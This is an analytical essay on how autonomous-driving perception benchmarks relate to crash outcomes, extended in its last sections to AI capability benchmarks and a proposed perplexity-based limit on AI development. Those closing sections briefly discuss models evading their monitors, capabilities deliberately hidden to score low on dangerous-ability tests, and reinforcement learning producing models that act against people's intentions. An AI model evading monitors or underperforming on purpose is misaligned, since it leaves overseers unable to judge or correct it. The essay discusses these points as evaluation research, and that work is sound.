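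Less serious events, such as hard braking and near misses, are common enough to study sooner, but researchers would first have to establish how well they predict injuries.

Companies also do not publish mAP or similar scores for the perception models in the cars they operate, and the models on public leaderboards are mostly research systems that are never used in cars carrying passengers. No public dataset appears to link models' perception scores to crash outcomes. KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset provide labelled drives for ranking models but no injury records for those models, and federal crash reports record outcomes without perception scores.

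Even the two most detailed investigations can't be used to link a crash to a benchmark score. The NTSB names the exact software version in the Uber SUV, but no benchmark score for that version has been published. The software version is blacked out in the technical analysis that Cruise released.

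## Which measures benchmarks, companies and regulators use

Nobody has data linking perception scores to injuries, so benchmark organizers, robotaxi companies and regulators have chosen their measures on other grounds. Their needs also differ. A public benchmark ranks detectors from many teams that don't share a planner. A company compares versions of its own software. A regulator has to judge whether a vehicle is safe enough, which can't be determined from a ranking.

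### PKL on the nuScenes leaderboard

Planning KL-Divergence (PKL), which compares a planner's output when given detected objects with its output when given the true objects, came closer to official use than the other planner-based metrics. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) described a software package for PKL in *Implementing Planning KL-Divergence*. They announced that nuScenes was adding the metric to its detection leaderboard and hoped other leaderboards would follow.

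nuScenes did add it, but not as the main score. Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025), in *nuScenes Revisited*, a history of the dataset by the company that made it, report that the detection task has measured PKL since 2020, while the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) remains the primary metric. They also trace the leaderboard's progress by NDS, which has risen a great deal since 2019 but more slowly of late.

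KITTI still builds its precision-recall curves from box overlap, according to cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation*. Waymo ranks detectors by variants of average precision (AP). Argoverse 2 also measures detection by AP, as Fong and colleagues note.

The reasoning behind the nuScenes leaderboard helps explain why PKL stayed secondary to NDS. Fong and colleagues wanted one list per task with one main score. KITTI has separate lists for each class and difficulty and no overall score, so most papers compared results only on cars at medium difficulty. NDS avoids this problem, and because each of its parts is an average over classes, a team can also see how many points it lost on pedestrians or on velocity. PKL can't be broken down this way. To find which box changed the plan, a team has to remove boxes one at a time and rerun the planner.

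Fong and colleagues also argue in defense of NDS that it correlates better with planning performance than mean average precision (mAP) does, citing Schreier and colleagues' CARLA experiment. That experiment gives the claim only limited support, because it used a modified version of NDS and the metric's small lead over mAP may be due to chance.

nuScenes has adopted other measures that address known gaps. Its tracking task reports the longest gap in each object's track, because losing a car for several seconds is worse than losing it briefly many times. The occupancy challenges that the nuScenes team runs with the research group OpenDriveLab score entries by ray-based mean IoU, the measure that Liu and colleagues devised to stop models gaining points for walls that are too thick. The organisers combine it with an error for the speed of moving objects. Neither measure needs a planner.

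### Waymo's scores for lidar and cameras

Waymo has changed its scores more than once, also without adding a planner. Its 2D leaderboard uses plain mAP, according to Waymo's *2D Detection*. The main 3D leaderboard weights each correct box by the accuracy of its heading, so a box whose heading is off by 10 degrees earns 94% of the credit. In Schreier and colleagues' results, a similar heading-weighted score tracked collisions slightly less well than AP did, which gives little reason to think the weighting helps.

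According to Waymo's rules, the 3D leaderboard also supports separate scores for objects within 35 metres, from 35 to 50 metres, and beyond 50 metres. The score for the nearest band still gives equal weight to a car 34 metres away and one 10 metres away. At 15 m/s, with 0.3 seconds before the brakes act, stopping for the first takes braking of 3.8 m/s², while no car could stop in time for the second.

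In Waymo's 2021 contest for real-time detection, only entries that took less than 70 milliseconds per frame could win. This limit was a simpler way to account for delay than Li, Wang and Ramanan's streaming test, but it was crude because delay below it carried no penalty.

The biggest departure from ordinary AP is on the camera-only leaderboard. A camera detector often finds an object and gets its direction right but misjudges how far away it is. Ordinary AP then counts both a false positive and a miss. *LET-3D-AP*, a 2022 paper from Waymo, proposed a score that forgives part of the distance error, and Waymo's *3D Camera-Only Detection* uses it for ranking. The calculation has three steps:

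1. Slide the predicted box along the line of sight until its centre is as close as possible to the true centre.
2. Accept the match if the boxes now overlap enough (an IoU of 0.5 for vehicles, 0.3 for pedestrians and cyclists) and the original distance error was below the tolerance, which is 10% of the true distance.
3. Give the match partial credit:

credit = 1 − distance error / tolerance

The ranking score, LET-3D-APL, multiplies precision by the average credit of the matched boxes. It does not adjust recall, so it penalises a distance error only once.

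The car in the earlier examples has its centre 17.25 metres ahead. A predicted box that is 1 metre off has an IoU of 0.64, which would fail Waymo's usual threshold of 0.7 for vehicles. Under the new rule, the tolerance is 1.7 metres and the box gets a credit of 0.42. The same 1-metre error on a car 50 metres away gets 0.8.

A tolerance that grows with distance is defensible. The braking needed to stop is roughly inversely proportional to distance, so placing an object 10% too far away makes a planner underestimate the braking by about 9%, however far away the object is. Later frames usually correct an error of that size. But the score is the same for a box placed too far away as for one placed too near by the same amount, although only the first makes the car brake too late. The score also doesn't reflect the false speeds that a tracker infers when the estimated distance jumps between frames.

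In *LET-3D-AP* (2022), some camera detectors outscored popular lidar detectors when the metric tolerated a 10% error in distance. This suggests that the camera detectors' main weakness was estimating distance. The paper goes too far in concluding that camera detectors could already surpass lidar detectors in use, because only a driving test would show whether a car can drive as well with the boxes they produce.

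Here are the main scores on these leaderboards side by side.

| Benchmark task | Main score | Added to plain AP or mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI object detection | AP, orientation similarity | heading |
| nuScenes detection | NDS | position, size, heading, velocity, attributes |
| nuScenes lidar segmentation | mIoU over 16 classes | nothing |
| nuScenes occupancy | ray-based mIoU and velocity error | first surface on each ray, velocity |
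| Waymo 2D detection | mAP | nothing |
| Waymo 3D detection | heading-weighted mAP | heading |
| Waymo camera-only detection | LET-3D-APL | tolerance for distance errors |

An organiser can compute every score in the table from the labels and the submitted predictions. None of these scores gives extra weight to an object in the ego vehicle's path.

### Detection scores in recent papers

Papers about detectors still report mAP and NDS, even when they are written by critics of such scores. For example, Liao and colleagues' 2026 paper on safety-oriented detection gives NDS next to its own scores. Papers about end-to-end models increasingly lead with driving results. The model in *DriveMamba* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also detects objects and maps the road, but the paper highlights its Driving Score of 53.54 on Bench2Drive, its collision rate of 0.13% on nuScenes and its speed of 17.9 frames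 per second.

Detection scores are also used to grade artificial driving video. *WorldLens* runs the detector BEVFusion, trained on real images, on generated scenes and reports its NDS. It tests road maps in the same way with mIoU, and occupancy with the ray-based score. The detector stays fixed, so a lower score indicates worse video. Detection or segmentation accuracy can fall by 30% to 50% even on video that looks good.

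The video may still be useful for testing a planner despite a fall like that. When Cao and colleagues replaced real photographs with rendered ones, segmentation got clearly worse but planning barely changed. *WorldLens* is therefore right to run planners on the generated scenes too. In its closed-loop tests, almost all the video models led to collisions or cars leaving the road.

### From boxes to rated paths

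Waymo and Motional, which made and owns nuScenes, have recently focused their new work on driving decisions. Waymo lists perception contests every year from 2020 to 2024, but only end-to-end driving and motion contests for 2025. In September 2026, Motional released nuReasoning, a dataset meant to teach driving systems to reason about rare situations (Motional, 2026).

For its end-to-end contest, Waymo collected 4,021 segments of unusual driving, such as a construction zone during a marathon or a pedestrian falling off a scooter. *WOD-E2E* (2025), the paper on the dataset, reports that such events make up less than 0.03% of daily driving, but the contest page gives the figure as less than 0.003%. The model receives camera images, the car's recent path and a route, and proposes a path for the next five seconds.

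Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving* sets out the ranking measure, the Rater Feedback Score. For each test scene, people rate three possible paths from 0 to 10. A proposed path that stays close enough to one of them gets that path's rating. If it strays outside the permitted margin, the score is

score = rating × 0.1^(r − 1), but at least 4

where r is the distance from the rated path divided by the margin. A path 1.2 margins away from one rated 9 scores 5.7, and anything beyond about 1.35 margins scores 4.

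The human ratings let the score accept more than one good way to drive, unlike distance from a single recorded path. But because of the minimum of 4, a path unlike any of the three rated paths scores at least 4, even if it hits someone, while a path close to one that raters gave a 2 scores 2. The test is also open-loop, so it can't show whether the car would recover from a mistake. A low score doesn't show whether the model failed to detect the hazard or detected it and planned a bad path, though a separate perception score could help distinguish the two.

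### What companies have published

Company researchers devised many of the task-aware metrics described earlier. The distance-weighted score with support distance error came from Waymo and Google, TIP from QCraft, planning-aware AP from TIER IV, and the coverage scores partly from Denso. Motional's researchers rescored the nuScenes submissions with PKL. So the companies clearly know that mAP leaves things out. But a paper on a metric doesn't show that the company uses it to decide which software goes on the road.

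The QCraft work is the most informative about private development because Li and Yang used the company's own road recordings and planner. The main objection to planner-based metrics doesn't apply to a company in that position, because it cares about errors that affect its own planner and can recompute old scores whenever the planner changes. Even so, TIP, PKL and NDS ranked QCraft's three detectors in the same order, so the extra work of planner-based scoring would not have changed which detector the company picked.

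Outsiders have to judge production cars by their behaviour. In *PAVE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that datasets such as KITTI and nuScenes can't be used to evaluate these cars, because people drove during the recordings or nobody noted whether a person or the car was driving. They used their own cameras to record over 100 hours of automated driving by cars from Tesla, NIO, XPeng and other makers. The dataset therefore shows what was around each car and what the car did, but not what its detector reported. The cars are also anonymised, so nobody can use the dataset to compare brands.

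One safety evaluation used a model trained to predict the cars' paths, which had an average error of 1.4 metres. This error measures how predictable the cars are rather than how safe they are, because a car that reliably brakes too late would also be easy to predict.

### Safety standards

A safety standard sets out what a manufacturer should demonstrate about a vehicle. Hoss and colleagues reviewed how the main standards dealt with perception in 2021. ISO and UL have both issued newer editions since, so the review describes earlier versions of these rules.

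ISO 26262, the established standard for electronic failures in cars, assumes that engineers can specify everything a component should do. They can't do this for perception, because nobody can describe every way a pedestrian might look. Developers supply examples instead, so there is no complete specification to test the system against.

ISO/PAS 21448 covers harm caused by a system that works as designed but doesn't perform well enough. It requires manufacturers to identify conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, such as bad weather or weak reflections, and to assess their effect. The sun glare and fog in the Tesla investigation are examples. The edition that Hoss and colleagues reviewed lists aspects of perception to check but leaves the tests to the manufacturer. It was written for driver assistance and says it probably doesn't go far enough for more automated vehicles.

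Under UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products, the manufacturer builds a safety case, which is a set of claims backed by evidence. In the draft that Hoss and colleagues reviewed, the evidence for acceptable perception had to include at least the rates of false negatives and false positives. They mention no maximum acceptable rate for either.

The United Nations rule on automated lane keeping comes closer to setting a threshold, since it requires a minimum field of view and requires the system to detect when something reduces it. An independent testing body checks the field of view with small targets, such as pedestrians and motorcycles, near its edge. The rule's minimum covers the range and width of the view but not how often the system's perception is correct. In the United States, NHTSA's testing framework suggests checking the range at which a car detects obstacles and whether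 it classifies them correctly, but does not specify many of the details.

A universal pass mark would be hard to set because the same error rate can be harmless or dangerous, depending on how the errors cluster and what the rest of the software does with them. Suppose a detector reports a phantom car in one frame out of a thousand. At ten frames a second, that is 36 phantom frames an hour. If the errors are independent, a tracker that requires four consecutive detections, like the one in Schreier and colleagues' system, will almost never react. But if all 36 come in a row, the car may brake for more than three seconds.

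The two rates in UL 4600 share AP's main weakness because they count every error equally. In the earlier example, detector A, which missed the car stopped ahead, has a better false negative rate than detector B, which missed only distant parked cars. A manufacturer can add measures that reveal this problem, but the minimum evidence wouldn't reveal it.

Policy documents can overstate what a detection score shows. The OECD catalogue lists NDS as supporting robustness as well as safety, because it measures detection in varied conditions. But NDS averages over those conditions, so a detector can do badly at night and still score well overall, as Guo and colleagues' separate night-time results suggest.

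### Why planner-based scores have not taken over

Some of the obstacles are practical, because PKL's planner needs a map and two seconds of each object's history. nuScenes has both, but only about a third of the 29 driving datasets in Fong and colleagues' comparison offer semantic maps, which mark features such as lanes and crossings. KITTI's object benchmark consists of separate labelled images, so it would also lack the object histories.

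Computing time is a good reason not to rank detectors by closed-loop driving. Schreier and colleagues needed four minutes per detector for offline scores, so 100 detectors would take less than 7 hours. In simulation, at three days each, they would take 300 days on one graphics card. Teams would also have to submit software for the simulator to run, whereas they now upload a file of predictions. Neither point is much of an objection to PKL, which is computed from recorded frames and submitted boxes.

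Adopting a new score need not prevent comparison with older results, because an organiser who keeps the submitted files can rescore them. Guo and colleagues, for example, computed PKL for every submission to the nuScenes challenge. Papers that report results only on the public validation data would still be limited to the old score.

PKL's dependence on one planner is harder to avoid. If PKL decided the ranking, teams would tune their detectors to a planner that ignores object types and has no route. They would also have to choose confidence cut-offs, and the order of two leading detectors reversed at some cut-offs. An organiser could use several planners and report the spread of their scores, but would have to explain to a losing team why its detector did well with one planner and badly with another.

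The evidence for these metrics is also weak. PKL's main support is a study in which untrained people judged animations. The main driving experiment didn't test PKL, and the plan-displacement scores it did test tracked collisions less well than AP did. In 2023, the best available evidence was against replacing mAP with a planner-based score.

### The case for simple scores and the case for change

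The simple scores also give consistent results. Fong and colleagues compared the mAP of published detectors on the validation data and hidden test data of three datasets. The correlation between the two was 0.997 for nuScenes, 0.898 for Waymo and 0.824 for KITTI. By the formula used earlier, about one pair of detectors in 40 would change order between validation and test data for nuScenes, one in seven for Waymo and one in five for KITTI. So a lead on nuScenes would usually reappear on similar data.

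Anyone proposing a replacement score should show that it ranks detectors consistently on new scenes, because a noisy score can't be a good guide to safety. Noise is a concern for PKL because its values vary so much with the ego vehicle's speed and surroundings. Consistency alone is not enough, since a benchmark could rank detectors by how well they find parked cars and produce the same order every time.

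The case for changing how detectors are scored is strongest at the top of the leaderboard. As progress on NDS slows, the leading entries get closer together, and small differences in score become a weaker guide to which detector would lead to better driving. PKL and mAP agreed closely across all the nuScenes submissions but much less among the competitive ones. That doesn't prove PKL right, but it gives a team choosing among the leaders good reason to check more than one metric.

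Organisers could act on this without choosing a planner. AP weighted by inverse distance tracked collisions best in the CARLA experiment, and it needs only the boxes that benchmarks already have. The same boxes are enough for a score that treats placing an object too far away differently from placing it too near, a distinction that Tanaka and colleagues' simulation supports for near objects. Organisers could add either score as a column next to mAP and rescore old entries without changing the official ranking.

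Adding a safety-oriented score to a leaderboard as an extra column may have little influence, however. nuScenes has measured PKL for years, but researchers still focus on NDS. They tend to improve the score that decides their rank, so a safety-oriented score will probably affect how they design detectors only if a leaderboard sorts by it or a buyer asks for it.

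## What carries over to other capability benchmarks

Researchers also rank language models and coding tools by benchmark scores, and it is tempting to draw a general lesson from driving:

1. A benchmark scores a component, or a task cut off from its surroundings.
2. Harm arises in the larger system around that component or task.
3. So before anyone uses the score to judge harm, someone has to test it against outcomes in that system.

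The conclusion is only that a test is needed, not what the result will be. In the main CARLA experiment, average precision had a correlation of about 0.9 with collisions, so driving is a poor example to use in arguing that benchmarks are worthless.

### Construct validity and predictive validity

Psychologists faced the same problem with personality tests, because nobody can observe a personality directly. A test has construct validity if it measures what its designers say it measures. It has predictive validity if its scores predict an outcome measured separately, usually later.

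A test can measure a skill correctly without predicting harm, and the reverse is also possible. In the example of the car stopped 15 metres ahead, average precision measured detection correctly but gave the more dangerous detector the higher score. Conversely, an insurer can predict crashes fairly well from a driver's age, which isn't a measure of skill.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, breaks construct validity into parts. A test has face validity if it looks like a test of the ability in question, and content validity if its tasks cover every important aspect of that ability. It has convergent validity if its results correlate with results on tests of similar abilities, and discriminant validity if they don't correlate with results on tests of other abilities. The review also lists criterion validity, which is usually taken to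 include predictive validity.

These distinctions show that a score's validity depends on what the score is claimed to measure. Average precision has decent content validity as a measure of object detection, but poor content validity as a measure of safety because it doesn't account for where the ego vehicle is going.

According to *Measuring what Matters*, construct validity is especially important for abstract abilities such as "reasoning". Models now get close to full marks on many narrow tests, so researchers are turning to tests of general abilities, and they disagree about what the results mean. Detection is simpler to test because an evaluator can compare a predicted box with a labelled car, whereas there is no labelled example of reasoning in general.

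One answer is to check whether benchmarks agree with each other. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) starts from the latent factor model, which in its standard form is

score of model i on benchmark j = loading of j × ability of i + error

A benchmark's loading is how strongly its scores reflect the hidden ability. If scores and ability are standardized and the errors are independent, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72. If MATH, FrontierMath and AIME 2024 all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should correlate more with each other than with scores on benchmarks of unrelated abilities.

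Agreement between benchmarks is useful for deciding whether a benchmark measures the capability it is named for, but it is not evidence about real-world outcomes, because the benchmarks may all leave out the same thing.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues that benchmark scores rank models roughly correctly but don't show how much better one is than another. The driving results suggest that even the ranking becomes unreliable when scores are close.

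### A large gain in code, a smaller one in releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows a gain on one software task through to the finished product. The study combines the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with records of their AI use. It measures the cumulative effect of three generations of AI tools on commits, which are saved changes to code. MIT Sloan, the business school where Demirer teaches, reports the effect on later stages of the work.

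| Measure | Increase with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Commits, with autocomplete | 40% |
| Commits, with interactive coding agents as well | 140% |
| Commits, with autonomous coding agents as well | 180% |
| Projects | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to steps that still depend on people. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. To see how little, suppose that output depends equally on work that AI speeds up (c) and work that only people do (h), and that both start at 1. In the standard formula for such cases,

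output = ( (c⁻³ + h⁻³) / 2 )^(−1/3)

If c rises by 180% to 2.8 and h stays at 1, output rises by 24%. Even if c rose without limit, output would rise by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, but the 24% rise is close to the 30% increase in releases.

More releases don't necessarily lead to more usage either. Across four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage.

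The study supports the premise that the larger system matters, and it shows that the size of a gain on one task can be a very poor guide to the size of the gain at the end. However, commits measure activity and are not a benchmark score, and the study's outcome is output rather than harm. The figures also don't show that commits rank the tools wrongly, since the tool that adds the most commits may also add the most releases.

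### Perplexity as a speed limit

In November 2026 a benchmark score became a candidate for limiting AI development. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that AI companies compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki is chief scientist at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The calculation uses the probability p that the model gave to each token, or fragment of text, that actually came next:

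loss = average of −ln(p) over all tokens

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower is better on both scales. Under the proposal, companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

Pachocki argues that tests of particular skills quickly stop being useful as models improve, while perplexity has stayed informative (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development*). The loss of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*). Pachocki links losses below 0.8 to transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. This is some evidence that loss predicts ability, but it comes from one company's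 models over a few years when much else about them also changed.

OpenAI's chief executive and president backed the idea a week later and called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

Like a detection score, loss measures one component. It describes a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems and writing working code. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic, a rival company, that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

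Kaplan's main objection is that loss doesn't measure whatever reinforcement learning adds. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives figures comparing OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
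| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Driving planners built on the same frozen features also differed widely in how well they drove. The problem extends beyond four models. thezvi (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training.

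Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A limit on which models are safe to build needs an upper bound, so a high loss doesn't show that a model is safe, though a low loss is a good reason to stop.

But this comparison doesn't include a measure of harm. The capability index is itself made of benchmark scores, so the figures show only that two measures of capability give different results. Kaplan tested whether the two measures converge, which is one part of construct validity, but nobody in the dispute has tested whether either one predicts harm.

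Kaplan also argues that the measure is easy to game. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a company could change its training at almost no cost so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a very capable model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, and −ln(0) is infinite.

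The remaining objection is that if a limit covers only pretraining, companies will put more research into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Larsen and colleagues, who forecast AI progress, accept much of this and still favour the limit. They think that auditors would notice blatant gaming, and that a partial limit can still slow development while others are added. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, and could catch up very quickly if the limit ended. Their defence seems right for perplexity as one limit among several, which is also how Pachocki framed it, but it would not justify treating a model as safe because its loss is high.

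### Where the analogy breaks down

Testing whether benchmark scores predict harm is unusually easy for driving systems. A driving system has a single task, collisions are physical events that anyone can count, and a simulator lets researchers change the detector while keeping everything else the same. People use general-purpose models to write code, ask about symptoms and draft contracts, and no simulator covers all of those uses.

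A detector does harm when it fails, but a general-purpose model can also do harm when it works well. For example, a model that is good at finding flaws in programs can help attackers as well as defenders. A higher score may therefore mean less harm in one use and more in another, so even the direction of the relationship between scores and harm is uncertain.

Misuse also has no agreed loss function. A rough one would be

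harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success, summed over all harmful uses

At best, a benchmark helps estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds. The number of attempts depends on who has access to the model and what safeguards are in place. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt some kind of attack, and a better model raises their chance of success from 1% to 2%, adding ten successful attacks a year. If estimates of the damage per attack run from $10,000 to $10 million, the added harm is between $100,000 and $100 million, and a more accurate benchmark would not narrow that range. Driving researchers also have to choose weights, such as how much worse a missed stop is than a needless one, but they at least agree that the missed stop is worse.

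### Testing one use at a time

Partial tests are still possible. A researcher can pick one use with a countable outcome, keep the users, tools and safeguards the same, and change only the model. The driving evidence is also partial, since most of it comes from simulated collisions in tests of a single planner.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed experiments in which Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company gave an AI coding assistant to randomly selected developers. Across 4,867 developers, those with the assistant completed 26% more tasks, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 46%. Random selection makes this better evidence that the assistant caused the gain than a comparison between developers who chose to use one and those who did not. But the trials measured completed tasks, so they could not show how much of the extra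 work was released.

Kaplan's proposed additions to loss include two tests of this kind. One checks directly whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and the other measures how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026) likewise argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that AI's share of the work of building new models and progress in monitoring them deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance scores.

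An outcome test has the blind spots of its designers, just as a planner-based metric has those of its planner. If the designers of a misuse test left out fraud, a model that is excellent at fraud would still score as safe. Ordinary benchmarks have gaps too, but people are less likely to mistake them for measures of harm.

People can also game an outcome-weighted score, as some competitors in CARLA did by ending routes early. If software companies had to report releases, they could split one release into three, but total usage would be harder to inflate.

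On tests of dangerous abilities, the incentive is reversed because a developer benefits from a low score. A model may do badly on a test of evading monitors because it lacks the ability or because the test failed to bring it out. For perplexity, Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors run an extra round of training to recover abilities that a company has deliberately hidden, and the same check would make sense here. Outside testers would need access to the model itself, which they can get only if the company agrees or a law requires it.
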